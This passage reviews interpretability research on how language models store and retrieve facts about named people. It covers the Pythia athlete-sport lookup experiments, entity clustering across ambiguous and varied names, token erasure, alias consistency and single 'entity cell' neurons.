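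Such neurons would make mistakes. A neuron that responds to both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan has to detect "Michael or Tim" followed by "Jordan or Duncan", so it also responds to Tim Jordan. But other neurons that respond to Michael Jordan would group him with different athletes. These neurons' outputs would all favour basketball, while their errors would point in different directions and largely cancel out.

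If this were the whole mechanism, each neuron would read the name tokens directly and write facts about the person directly, so none of the five MLP layers would depend on another's output. To test this, the team cut the connection between each pair of MLP layers by replacing what one passed to the other with an average, while leaving its effect on later attention heads intact. Performance dropped significantly, most of all when they cut connections from layer 2. This is fairly weak evidence against the hypothesis, because an earlier layer might just be applying some fixed change to the tokens, such as doubling the surname's vector.

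A better test compared different facts about the same person. If a neuron recognises Michael Jordan and then writes everything the model stores about him, removing it should affect all of those facts equally. The researchers found nine facts about Jordan that Pythia could complete, removed the neurons in layers 2 to 6 one at a time, and recorded how much each removal affected each answer. The effects on different facts were almost uncorrelated, except for a moderate correlation between the year the NBA drafted him and the year of one of his Olympic appearances, possibly because both answers are years.

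This result comes from a single athlete, and other neurons may compensate when one is missing. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that each of these neurons retrieves a whole biography. If Michael Jordan neurons exist, each one seems to supply only some of the facts about him.

The last test asked where the AND takes place. The team compared a neuron's activation on the full name with its activation on names that share only one part, such as Keith Jordan and Michael Smith. They called the result the *non-linear excess*:

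excess = activation on Michael Jordan − average on other Jordans − average on other Michaels + average on names with neither part

If a neuron just adds 2 for "Michael" and 3 for "Jordan", its excess is 5 − 3 − 2 + 0 = 0. An AND that outputs 1 for the full name and 0 otherwise gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. An OR gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The researchers computed the averages over every combination of about 100 first names and 100 surnames in their set.

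They computed the excess before and after each neuron's nonlinear function, which in Pythia is GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU. For example, a neuron's input might be 1 for Michael Jordan, 0 for Keith Jordan, 0 for Michael Smith and −1 for Keith Smith. The excess of the input is 1 − 0 − 0 + (−1) = 0. A ReLU turns the −1 into 0, which raises the excess to 1, so this neuron has computed the AND itself. If the inputs are instead 3, 0, 0 and 0, the excess is already 3 before the ReLU, so some earlier layer must have combined the names and this neuron passes the result on.

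For each athlete, the team added up the excess that arose inside the neurons, weighting each neuron by how strongly it writes to the sport scores through head 20. The median sum was about 23% of the total excess in those scores, far below what a one-step mechanism would produce. Most of the combination seems to happen in earlier neurons whose output these neurons read. The researchers warn that they made many subjective choices in designing this measure and don't want to rely on it too heavily. Together with the low correlations and the cut connections, though, this result makes the strict one-step account very unlikely.

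### Scrambling the name before looking it up

The team next proposed *hash and lookup* to explain what earlier layers might prepare for later ones. In computing, a hash function turns an input into an output that looks random, so that similar inputs no longer have similar outputs. Under this hypothesis, the first few MLP layers would turn each pair of names into a vector almost perpendicular to the vector for any other pair, even one that shares a first name or surname. Later layers would then recognise particular vectors and add the facts.

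Hashing would solve the problem of the crossed names. If each player's vector is a sum of name parts, a neuron whose key is the sum of all basketball players' vectors can't respond to Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan without also responding to Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan. After hashing, the four names have unrelated vectors, so the key can include the two players and leave out the other two names. Hashing would also explain why different neurons matter for different facts about Jordan, since a basketball neuron and a Chicago neuron could each respond to his hashed vector independently.

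The strict form of the hypothesis implies that the hashing layers treat every name alike and add no information about sport to what was in the tokens. A linear probe's accuracy should therefore stay flat through these layers and rise abruptly once lookup begins. Google DeepMind's researchers trained a new probe after each layer on 80% of the names and tested it on the other 20%, using ten random splits. Accuracy rose fairly gradually from 50%, the level possible with the summed tokens alone. A noticeable rise between layers 4 and 5 is some sign of specialisation, but there was no clean boundary between a hashing stage and a lookup stage.

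The team also compared known names with unknown ones, which they created by recombining athletes' first names and surnames and spot-checked with web searches. Known names produced larger MLP outputs even in layers 1 and 2. Pure hashing can't produce this difference, because it involves no knowledge of which names belong to real people.

The best evidence in favour of hashing came from measuring how far each layer departs from addition. If a layer treated the two name parts additively, its outputs would satisfy

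MLP(Michael Jordan) + MLP(Tim Duncan) = MLP(Michael Duncan) + MLP(Tim Jordan)

The researchers measured the distance between the two sides and divided it by the distance they got with unrelated unknown names on the right. A ratio of 0 means the layer has kept the additive structure, and a ratio of 1 means Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan are no closer to the two athletes than the unrelated names are. The MLP layers mostly scored between 0.6 and 0.7. In the residual stream, which also carries the original sum forward, the ratio rose from about 0.3 after layer 2 to 0.5 after layer 6.

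Any nonlinear layer breaks additive structure to some extent, so the team repeated the measurement after shuffling the layers' weights. The ratio fell to between 0.2 and 0.4. Training has evidently made these layers better at separating names that share a part, as hashing requires, but the layers may also do other things.

The team also found a neuron in layer 5 that looks like part of a lookup table. Given the names of one random baseball player and one random athlete from the other two sports, the neuron is more active on the baseball player's name about 89% of the time. Removing it raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, so the model relies on it.

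This neuron partly amplifies an existing signal, since it responds to directions that already favour baseball and writes more of the same. When the researchers removed those directions from its input weights, it still ranked a baseball player above another athlete 83% of the time. They then tried to show that it recognises individual players by removing from each athlete's vector everything in the span of all the other athletes' vectors. The neuron still performed slightly better than chance, at 60%. They later realised that this result doesn't establish that it recognises individuals, because if every baseball player's vector is a shared baseball direction plus noise, the procedure can leave some of the shared direction behind. The neuron also responds to "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External Links", so it isn't devoted to baseball.

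All of these results are compatible with a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which early layers mostly separate names from one another but also add a little information about sport, and later layers add much more. The team thinks there may be some truth in this, but found it extremely hard to test because almost any gradual improvement would be consistent with it.

### Multi-token embeddings

After failing to explain the five layers, Nanda and colleagues proposed a way to describe the layers' output. A model looks up each token's embedding, so nobody expects to find an algorithm behind it. They suggest that the early layers look up names in the same way. These layers recognise the last few tokens as one unit and produce a *multi-token embedding*, a vector from which linear readings can extract attributes such as the person's sport. The unit can also have three parts, as in "Queen Elizabeth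 II".

The idea depends on the early layers responding mainly to the name itself. The near-complete success of name-only prompts supports this for athletes. To test it more generally, the team ran Pythia 2.8B on ordinary text and compared the vector at each token with the vector the model produced when given only that token and the few before it. If early layers used only nearby tokens, the two vectors should be almost identical. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, was above 0.9 at layer 0 but often below 0.95, and it declined gradually up to layer 10. The largest differences came at punctuation and at common words such as "and" and "of". So early layers specialise in nearby text but also use some of the wider context.

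Nanda and colleagues recommend that researchers treat the lookup as a black box. They argue that the behaviour people most want to understand arises in the middle and late layers, which use facts about Michael Jordan regardless of how the model retrieved them, so it's enough to find out which attributes the multi-token embedding contains and which later components read them. They concede that without understanding the mechanism, it is hard to be sure that one has found every fact the early layers add.

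A large enough sparse autoencoder might find a direction in the model's activations that means "is Michael Jordan", but finding it wouldn't explain how thousands of overlapping neurons compute it from the two tokens of his name.

### Whether memorised facts leave anything to explain

The Google DeepMind team also argues more generally that there may be nothing to find. They distinguish *microfeatures*, which describe one example or a few closely related ones ("is Michael Jordan"), from *macrofeatures*, which many examples share ("first name is George"). A network that generalises needs macrofeatures that help with its task. For example, an image classifier can detect edges as a step towards recognising an object, so finding an edge detector teaches a researcher something about how the classifier works.

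Pure memorisation has no such shortcut. Knowing that Tim Duncan played basketball doesn't help the model work out that George Brett played baseball, so it has to store the two facts separately. The intermediate steps can contain only macrofeatures that don't help, partial versions of the answer, or arbitrary mixtures of individual people. A neuron might output 3 for LeBron James, 1 for the baseball player Aaron Judge and some other number for every other athlete. Listing these outputs describes the neuron exactly within the set, but the list is just another lookup table. Training has produced tables that add up to the right answers, and on this view there is no simpler explanation of why they do.

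The argument is persuasive for pure memorisation, but only because the definition rules out useful intermediate features. Recalling athletes' sports isn't quite pure memorisation, because the 50% accuracy of the summed tokens shows that name parts carry some information, and a name's cultural origin may add a little more. The researchers call this "memorisation with rules of thumb" and accept that it makes sense to look for features behind the rules.

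In a March 2024 update on its Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability team looked for the features that led a model to name the sports of Michael Jordan, Babe Ruth and Serena Williams. Features that respond to the ends of full names, such as "John Cena" or "Carl Jung", contributed to the answer at "Jordan" and "Ruth" but not at "Williams". The team suspected that the model had linked tennis to "Serena" alone. When the team replaced the surnames of a handful of athletes with "Smith", the model's answer changed for exactly those athletes where the end-of-name features had contributed. A model may therefore use the combination of names for one athlete and a single distinctive token for another.

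The argument also doesn't exclude structure in how the tables add up. For instance, each neuron might be a weak classifier whose errors are independent of the others'. Google DeepMind's researchers mention this possibility, but they had no efficient way to search through such hypotheses, and each one they rejected had close variants that remained open.

Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of data made this harder. They studied 1,500 facts in five layers with about 10,000 neurons each. A choice between three sports contains at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits, so the answers contain at most about 2,400 bits in total. Each neuron reads from and writes to a residual stream of 2,560 dimensions, which gives the five layers roughly 250 million weights. Many different explanations of those weights could fit so few answers equally well. The neurons also have other functions, since the team expects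 that Pythia can recall more than 50,000 facts in total. A neuron that seems to respond to an arbitrary mixture of athletes might make sense to someone who could see everything else it responds to.

To avoid this problem, the researchers trained small networks to memorise random labels for pairs of integers. They knew all the data for this task and could generate as much as they liked. These networks were no easier to interpret, which suggests that too little data wasn't the only obstacle.

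### Designed memories and later verdicts

Some researchers have approached the question from the other end, by building a memory that they understand. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, construct MLP layers that store facts instead of reverse-engineering trained ones. A later construction, in Hazy Research's *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026), compares an input q with every stored key k and returns a weighted sum of the stored values v:

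output = K(k₁, q)v₁ + K(k₂, q)v₂ + … + K(kₙ, q)vₙ

K measures how similar two inputs are after the layer has transformed them. If q is the vector for Michael Jordan, its similarity to his own key is large and its similarity to the other keys is small, so the sum is close to the value stored for him. This works only if the keys for Michael Smith and Keith Jordan differ enough from his, which is what hashing was supposed to achieve. Under certain conditions, the construction stores facts at the best rate that information theory allows, so an efficient memory can have a short explanation. The construction doesn't show whether training produces a memory like this in Pythia.

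In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes the premise that neurons are hopelessly entangled. He argues that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition, and that most neurons are now understandable in models of up to trillions of parameters. His main reanalysis is of InceptionV1, an image model whose last layer had almost no neurons that were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He presents his view as a working hypothesis. Even if it holds for language models, describing each neuron would only partly explain the athlete lookup. The baseball neuron is fairly easy to describe, but the team still couldn't explain how it and the other neurons together give the right sport for 86% of names.

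The team gave up on working out the mechanism after six or seven person-months of work. In a later review on the same page as the original post, Nanda called the results "fairly negative" and recommended other approaches to interpretability. By December 2025 the whole DeepMind group had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering and was choosing problems for their direct use in making AI safe, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

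Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change in December 2026. The team's long-term aim had been to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey writes that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Much of the reasoning is about urgency. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so it is more important to monitor their activations. This is a reason to do safety work first, but it doesn't affect whether a lookup like Pythia's can be explained.

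## Surnames, aliases and shared names

In the Pythia experiments, each athlete appeared under a single full name. Ordinary text also contains *ambiguity*, where several people share a name. "Obama" can refer to Barack Obama or Michelle Obama, so a model has to work out from the surrounding words which one is meant. Another problem is *variability*, where one person has several names. A news article may call the same man "Barack Obama", "President Obama" and "Obama", and a model that has learned something about him under one of these names needs to retrieve it under the others.

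A simple solution to either problem makes the other worse. If a model gave every "Obama" the same vector, it would merge the two Obamas. If it gave each form of a name its own unrelated vector, it would have to learn every fact about Barack Obama separately for each form of his name.

### Grouping mentions by entity

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, measured how well GPT-2, Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B handle both problems. They used about 164,000 sentences from ZELDA, a dataset that links names in text to entities, and kept the 7,877 entities with at least five mentions. These include places, teams and organisations as well as people, and the paper gives no separate scores for people.

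For each mention, the researchers recorded the vector at the final name token. The transformer computes each token's vector using only that token and earlier ones, so in "Obama left office in January 2017", the vector at "Obama" can't reflect the rest of the sentence. The researchers therefore gave the model each sentence twice in a row and took the vector from the second copy, where attention can reach every word of the first.

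They then averaged the vectors of each entity's mentions and assigned every mention to the entity with the nearest average. *Purity* is the share of mentions in such a cluster that belong to its most common entity. *Inverse purity* is the share of an entity's mentions that ended up in its own cluster. Suppose the data contain ten mentions of Barack Obama and five of Michelle Obama. If Barack's cluster contains eight of his own mentions and one of hers, its purity is 8/9 ≈ 0.89 and its inverse purity is 8/10 = 0.80. The F1 score combines the two:

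F1 = 2 × purity × inverse purity / (purity + inverse purity) ≈ 0.84

This score becomes meaningless when the vectors have thousands of dimensions. Each vector counts towards its own entity's average and pulls that average slightly closer to itself. In 4,096 dimensions, this is enough for completely random vectors to score 0.99. In 20 dimensions, they score 0.01. Sakata and colleagues therefore reduced the models' vectors to 20 dimensions with *linear discriminant analysis* (LDA), which looks for the directions that maximise

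distance between different entities' averages / spread of each entity's own mentions

In this 20-dimensional subspace, Llama 2 7B reached an F1 of 0.90, only 3% below its score with all 4,096 dimensions.

To test the models on difficult names, the team measured each name's ambiguity by its entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of its occurrences that refer to entity i. "Ohio" refers to the state 198 times and to the river 12 times, so its entropy is about 0.22 with natural logarithms. "Oxford" can mean the city, the university, a town in Mississippi or a parliamentary constituency, and its entropy is about 1.20. The team measured how much an entity's names vary by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one name into another, dividing by the length of the longer name, and averaging over all pairs of the entity's names. Turning "Obama" into "Barack Obama" takes seven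 edits, so someone with only these two names would score 7/12 ≈ 0.58.

Each overall score is the area under a curve of F1 against difficulty, so it is roughly an average over easy and hard cases. At their best layers, the models scored 0.8 to 0.9 for ambiguous names and 0.66 to about 0.8 for varied ones. GPT-2, by far the smallest, was the weakest on both. The table shows how the scores develop in Llama 2 7B.

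| Layer | Ambiguous names | Varied names |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (token embeddings) | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| 8 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 16 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| 32 | 0.88 | 0.64 |

At layer 0, every "Georgia" has the same embedding, so the country and the US state overlap completely. By layer 8, they form separate groups. Different names for the same entity take a few layers longer to group together, and they drift apart again in the second half of the model. Sakata and colleagues suggest that preparing to predict the next word interferes with the grouping. Names with almost no letters in common were hard to group even at the best layer. For the basketball team Saski Baskonia, whose other names include "Taugrés", Llama 2 7B's F1 was only 0.5.

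### What the scores say about ordinary reading

Fitting LDA requires labels for which entity each mention refers to, and Sakata and colleagues don't describe holding any mentions out of the fit. Some of the separation may therefore come from fitting the subspace to the same mentions it then separates. A linear probe they trained on 80% of the data scored about 0.9, but it used the same 20 dimensions, so the labels of the test mentions may already have influenced its input.

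The F1 of 0.90 is also weak evidence that context is being used. FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector regardless of the sentence, scored 0.85 after the same reduction. Only 602 of the roughly 24,000 names in the data are ambiguous, so spelling alone identifies most entities. The scores for ambiguous names are more informative, because FastText reached only 0.35 on those. However, random vectors scored 0.67 on them when each occurrence of a name got a different vector. Part of the jump between layers 0 and 1 may therefore arise just because occurrences of "Georgia" no longer have identical vectors. For varied names, GPT-2 scored 0.66, only slightly better than FastText's 0.61, while the larger models did clearly better than both.

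The scores may not apply to ordinary reading, mainly because the test repeats the sentence. A model that reads "Obama left office in January 2017" once has no earlier words to help it identify "Obama". The scores show that the model can distinguish entities after seeing the whole sentence, but not that it does so when it first reaches the name. In an ordinary article, an earlier "Barack Obama" may make clear who is meant, or the model may identify the person only at a later token. Sakata and colleagues give no scores for sentences read once, so the size of the difference is unknown.

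Researchers tested whether Llama 2 13B can use the vector of a mention to identify the entity it refers to. They copied the vector into the position of X in questions of the form "Does X refer to A or B?" The wrong option was an entity with a similar vector, such as San Diego for San Francisco. With vectors from layer 4, the model chose correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It tended to do better on entities that formed cleaner clusters, but the correlation was weak, at 0.18.

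### A name, layer by layer

Clustering compares finished mentions, while *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) studies how a mention develops by having a model describe its own intermediate vectors in words. The researchers ran Vicuna 13B, a chat model based on Llama, on "Diana, Princess of Wales" and saved the vector at the last token after each early layer. They then wrote a second prompt with three examples of an entity followed by a short description, and then the placeholder "x". They replaced the vector at "x" with each saved vector, at the layer it came from, and let the model write the next description.

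Vicuna described a country in the United Kingdom when given the vectors from layers 1 and 2, a country in Europe with layer 3, a title for queens with layer 4, and the title of the Prince of Wales's wife with layer 5. It did not describe Diana herself until layer 6. The vector at "Wales" thus seems to incorporate the name from back to front. Given "Alexander the Great", the model described Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and then Alexander.

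The layers after the patch can add facts, so the description of Diana's humanitarian work may not have been in the vector at layer 6. But the second prompt doesn't contain the word "Diana", so the information that identified her must have come from the patched vector. At layer 5, that vector apparently didn't yet contain enough information from "Diana" for the later layers to identify her.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues repeated the test with the 200 most popular and 200 least popular entities in PopQA, a set of questions about entities from Wikidata. They scored each description by its word overlap with Wikipedia's description of the entity. The overlap rose over the first five layers and then slowly declined. It was much lower for the unpopular entities. The decline may be an artefact, because the layers before the patch still process the placeholder "x", and later words can attend to what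 is left of it.

As the vector at the final name token comes to represent the person, the individual tokens become harder to read from it. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained linear probes on ordinary text, each predicting from a single vector either the current token or the token one, two or three places earlier. They applied the probes to the subjects of CounterFact prompts that Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B complete correctly. The probes stayed accurate for many layers on most tokens, but on the last token of a subject, such as "Young" in "Neil Young", their accuracy in predicting both "Neil" and "Young" fell quickly in the early layers.

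The researchers call this *token erasure*. It was much weaker at the first and middle tokens of a name. When the subject was a single token, the probes could still identify the preceding word almost perfectly, which makes sense because that word isn't part of the name. Words that the tokenizer splits, such as "northeastern", showed the same erasure as names, so the early layers may process both the same way.

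Feucht and colleagues turned the effect into a score for detecting units that a model treats as one item. It compares the probabilities that the probes give to the correct tokens at layer 1 and layer 9. It rewards drops for tokens inside the unit and penalises drops for tokens before it. For "Neil Young":

score = (drop for "Young" + drop for "Neil" − three drops for preceding tokens) / 5

The three penalties come from probing for the words before the name, once at "Young" and twice at "Neil". If the probes' probabilities fall by 0.8 for "Young", 0.7 for "Neil" and 0.1 for each of the three others, the score is (0.8 + 0.7 − 0.3)/5 = 0.24. In 500 Wikipedia articles, the method picked out about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2 7B. About 45% of them were names or split words, but the method missed nearly all the other names and split words. For Llama 3 8B, only 5% of the sequences were names or split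 words. Erasure is therefore clear on average but a poor way to detect individual names. The team tested only entities that the models could recall facts about, so they can't say whether an invented name would show the same erasure.

### Getting the name back

A linear probe can fail to find information that the model can still use, so "erasure" does not necessarily mean that the name's tokens are gone. In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025), Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski tried to make models reproduce a whole name from the vector at its last token. They fed this vector into the model as if it were the embedding of an ordinary word, followed by a *task vector* trained to make the model write out a name. They trained only the task vector. They used sentences from CoNLL-2003, a standard collection of text with labelled names, and Pythia and Phi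 models of up to about seven billion parameters.

The best models, Pythia 6.9B, Phi-2 and Phi-3, reproduced up to 65% of names exactly. Vectors from the middle layers worked best. Phi-2 reproduced only 9% of arbitrary three-token sequences when trained in the same way, so the models evidently handle names differently from other groups of tokens. How often a name occurs in training text mattered more than its length, so a model can recover a long, common name more easily than a short, rare one.

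Phi-2 got 93% of names right when it also had the original sentence, where it could use the vector to find the name and copy it. The model seems to learn a common name as a single item from which it can regenerate the spelling, much as it would for a word in its vocabulary, but it relies on looking back at the tokens for a rare name.

This fits with token erasure, although the two studies used different models. The vector at "Young" may no longer contain "Neil" in a form that a probe trained on ordinary text can detect, but if the vector identifies the musician, later layers can recover "Neil" from it.

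The errors also suggest that the vector identifies a person rather than a string of letters. Phi-2 turned "Rangoon" into "Yangon", the city's current name. It also turned "Major" into "John Major", which counted as a failure because the task was to repeat the exact mention, but the surname seems to have led the model to a full name that wasn't in the mention. In other cases the model gave the wrong name, turning "M. Waugh" into "J. Waugh" and "Roberto Mancini" into "Carlo Mazzone", another figure from Italian football. These examples come from a random sample of failures, and nobody counted how often a surname produced the right full name.

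Morand and colleagues also averaged the vectors of all the tokens in a name instead of using only the last token's vector. Averaging made it easier to reproduce the name but harder to find related facts, such as the country a landmark is in. The last token's vector therefore seems to hold relatively more information about the entity and less about its spelling.

### When only a first name is available

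The first name "Donald" could be followed by "Trump" or "Duck". In *You are grounded!*, Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020) tested whether models of that time defaulted to a famous person when given only a first name. They ended prompts with the first names of people prominent in the US news or in history, and checked whether the model's most probable continuation was that person's surname. The prompts imitated a CNN report, a new biography, and someone introducing their best friend.

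GPT-2 XL completed the surnames of 62% of the people from the news when the prompt mentioned CNN, and 21% when the prompt introduced a friend. The table shows the most probable continuation for some common first names.

| First name | CNN report | New biography | Best friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald | Trump (99%) | Trump (93%) | Trump (34%) |
| Marco | Rubio (98%) | Polo (68%) | no surname |
| Benjamin | Netanyahu (79%) | Franklin (61%) | no surname |
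| Robert | Mueller (82%) | F. Kennedy (14%) | no surname |

The training data made a large difference. GPT, the predecessor of GPT-2, was trained mainly on fiction and completed only 7% of the news surnames after the CNN prompt. Transformer-XL, trained on Wikipedia, favoured historical figures.

Completing a surname doesn't show that a model links the first name to a particular person, since it might just have learned that "Trump" often follows "Donald". Two results make this explanation less convincing. Whether a model completes "Marco" with "Rubio" or "Polo" depends on the wording of the prompt, so the model uses more than the preceding word. Shwartz and colleagues also had models continue "Donald is a" with 150 tokens. Even with the name removed, a simple classifier could tell GPT-2 XL's continuations from those for other male names with an average F1 of 0.92, compared with an average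 of 0.55 over all names. The model's association between "Donald" and Donald Trump apparently affected what it wrote even though the prompt gave no surname.

These figures describe models from 2018 and 2019, and they measure only what the models wrote, not how they processed "Donald" internally. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) uses the same kind of association deliberately. To predict a person's nationality from their name, it instructs a model to list real famous people with the same name, including people who share only the first name or surname. A model that can list famous Donalds on request may still treat Donald as an ordinary name in a story about a friend, so the paper doesn't update the findings from 2020.

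### The same question under another name

A model that has learned that Pelé was a footballer should also be able to say so when a question calls him Edson Arantes do Nascimento. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested this with Wikipedia redirects, the pages that send a reader from an alternative title to the main article. Their dataset, RedirectQA, contains questions that ask for the same fact about an entity under its main title and under other names, such as a birth name, pseudonym, abbreviation or misspelling. They tested 13 models, from Pythia 410M to OLMo 2 32B and GPT-4o mini.

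Pythia 12B gave the right occupation for David Guetta, a DJ, but called him an actor when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. In a preliminary test on almost 14,500 pairs of questions, the model got one right and the other wrong in 23.7% of cases. The counts imply that when Pythia answered correctly under the main title, it failed under the other name about 40% of the time, and that when it failed under the main title, it answered correctly under the other name only about 8% of the time.

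In the main test, all 13 models were fairly consistent across differences in spelling, accents and punctuation. They were least consistent with alternative names and abbreviations, especially initials. Larger models within a family tended to be more consistent.

Some of these changes may come from guessing rather than from how a model stores facts. If a model hasn't learned a person's sport, a different name can prompt a different guess. Pythia gave baseball as José García Castro's sport but correctly gave football when the prompt used his nickname, Pepillo II. A lucky guess could explain this as easily as a stored fact that only the nickname retrieves.

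Nishida and colleagues also asked whether models learn facts separately for each name. If models do, accuracy under "Jack Back" should depend on how often that name occurs in the training data, not on how often the data mentions David Guetta under other names. For models with public training data, the researchers counted both kinds of mention and computed partial correlations, which measure how each count relates to accuracy after controlling for the other.

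In Pythia 12B, accuracy on alternative names had a partial correlation of 0.15 with the entity's total count and 0.06 with the count of the specific name. For main titles, the figures were 0.15 and about zero. Facts a model learns under one name therefore seem to help when another name is used. Some of this pooling may happen in single neurons, such as the layer 2 neuron that *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) lists for Barack Obama. But the correlations are small, and in OLMo 2 32B, accuracy on alternative names correlated more strongly with the count of the specific name (0.11) than with the entity's total count (0.07). The correlations also can't show how the pooling works, because the team did not examine the models' activations.

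A model may answer questions under both names without being able to tell that they belong to the same entity. When the researchers asked Pythia 12B directly, it recognised only 33% of true pairs and rejected 71% of false ones, an average of 52%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. The facts may be connected inside the model even if it can't reliably say that the two names are equivalent.

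Sakata and colleagues found that names had a similar effect on answers when they asked Llama 2 7B when organisations were founded and where they were headquartered. The most common answer accounted for an average of 71% of responses for 20 organisations with similar names, and 39% for 20 with very different names. The wrong dates were often close to each other. The model gave 1847 for "Holy Cross Brothers" and 1845 for "Brothers of Holy Cross", so it may have retrieved an approximate period under both names.

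None of these studies measured how much less a model recalls about a person when a question uses only the surname. RedirectQA includes surnames and first names, but Nishida and colleagues counted them together with other alternative names and abbreviations. They also removed redirects that match another entity's name, which excluded many ambiguous cases. Morand and colleagues recovered a full name from "Major" but did not ask for facts about him. Shwartz and colleagues tested first names but looked at what followed them, not whether the model could answer questions.

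A direct comparison of fact recall from partial and full names is therefore missing. Researchers could make one by putting "Obama", "Barack" and "Barack Obama" into otherwise identical prompts for several facts, then using activation patching to test whether the three names' vectors are interchangeable. They would also need to vary the preceding text, because "Obama" is the same token at the start of a prompt and after a paragraph about Barack Obama, but the model has very different information available in the two positions.

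### Two people with the same full name

A full name doesn't always remove the ambiguity. The athlete Michael Jordan shares his name with a well-known machine-learning researcher. If a prompt begins "Michael Jordan", the vector at "Jordan" must be the same whichever man the rest of the sentence is about. The vector could contain facts about both men, or facts about the athlete could displace those about the researcher. If it contains both, later layers could use the rest of the prompt to choose between them. If the prompt begins "The computer scientist Michael Jordan", the early layers can already use "computer scientist" at the name itself.

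Llama 2 7B separates the two Georgias, which shows that a model can distinguish entities with identical names once it has processed the context. Sakata and colleagues report no comparable result for two people with the same name. Their method would also miss a confusion between two people if only one of them appeared in the dataset.

Tests of factual recall often exclude shared names. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) asked models for people's birthdays and used only names that lead directly to one person's Wikipedia page, with no link to a page listing others with that name. Nishida and colleagues excluded entities that share their main name with another entity. These exclusions give every question a single correct answer, but they prevent the tests from showing how a model stores facts about two people with the same name.

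Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, collected 500 names that each belong to several people or other entities on Wikipedia, 4.6 on average. They gave models five retrieved Wikipedia passages for each name and asked for a biography based only on those passages. Llama 2 13B wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970, combining a swimmer's birth year with the year of death of an American football figure of the same name. Wikipedia supports each date, but no real Dick Hanley matches both.

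FActScore, a common measure of accuracy, checks each statement separately and gave this biography 100%. Chiang and Lee's version first groups statements a reader would take to be about one person, then checks each group against a single Wikipedia page. In human evaluations, this version scored biographies by the open models Llama and Tulu 8% to 16% lower than FActScore did. ChatGPT was better at distinguishing between people.

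In these tests, the models took their facts from passages in the prompt, often with titles that distinguished the namesakes. The errors show that a model can merge two people while reading about them, but not whether it has also merged them in its weights. To test for that, researchers would have to remove the passages and ask about facts the model can recall for both people, first with the shared name alone and then with a few words before it that identify one of them.

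## A single neuron for Barack Obama

Facts that a model learns about a person under one name are partly available under that person's other names. The simplest explanation would be a single component that responds to Barack Obama however a text refers to him and gives later layers access to everything the model knows about him. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, published in April 2026 by Itay Yona and three colleagues, describes neurons that nearly fit this explanation in Qwen2.5 7B, an open 28-layer model from Alibaba. The researchers call them *entity cells*.

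The phrase "a single neuron for Barack Obama" alludes to the *grandmother cell* of neuroscience, a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to your grandmother. Neuroscientists have found cells in the human medial temporal lobe, a region involved in memory, that respond to one concept across many different images. *From Observation to Intervention* (Salehjahromi, Zadegan and colleagues, 2026) reviews these recordings, cautions against reducing a concept to one cell, and notes that researchers can rarely manipulate the same human cells they have recorded from. In a language model, researchers can switch off or amplify any neuron and rerun the same sentence.

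Researchers had earlier searched language models for *knowledge neurons*, which each respond to one fact. Dai and colleagues (2022) located them by comparing different phrasings of the same fact, such as where someone was born. Chen, Dejl and Toni note in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts* that such work mostly covered facts about entities, often with one-token answers, in smaller models. An entity cell for Obama would be more general, since it should matter for recalling his birthplace, his wife and his party. The Google DeepMind team had found little sign of such a neuron for Michael Jordan in Pythia.

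### Ranking neurons by consistency

Yona and colleagues chose 200 popular entities from PopQA. They classed 48 as people (including Thor and King Arthur), 82 as places and 6 as organisations. Most of the other 64 are films and television series. For each entity, they wrote prompts that keep the name and vary the attribute, such as "The origin of Barack Obama" and "The role of Barack Obama". They recorded the activation of every MLP neuron at the final name token and looked for the most consistently active neuron.

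Some neurons have large activations on almost any text, so the researchers first put all neurons on a common scale. They measured each neuron's average activation and standard deviation over 399 generic prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in", and computed

z = (activation − generic average) / generic standard deviation

A neuron with a generic average of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2 has z = 6 when its activation is 1.3. The *stability score* then combines the z values from all the prompts about one entity:

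S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

The numerator is large for neurons that respond strongly to the entity, and the denominator lowers the score of those whose response depends on the attribute. A tiny constant in each denominator prevents division by zero. Take two invented neurons with these z values:

| Prompt | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| "The origin of Barack Obama" | 5 | 3 |
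| "The role of Barack Obama" | 7 | 15 |
| "The location of Barack Obama" | 5 | 3 |
| "The reputation of Barack Obama" | 7 | 15 |
| Mean | 6 | 9 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 6 |
| Stability score | 6²/1 = 36 | 9²/6 = 13.5 |

Neuron B is more active on average, but it seems to respond to roles and reputations as much as to Obama, so neuron A scores higher. Because the formula squares the mean, a neuron whose activation is consistently far below its usual level can also score highest.

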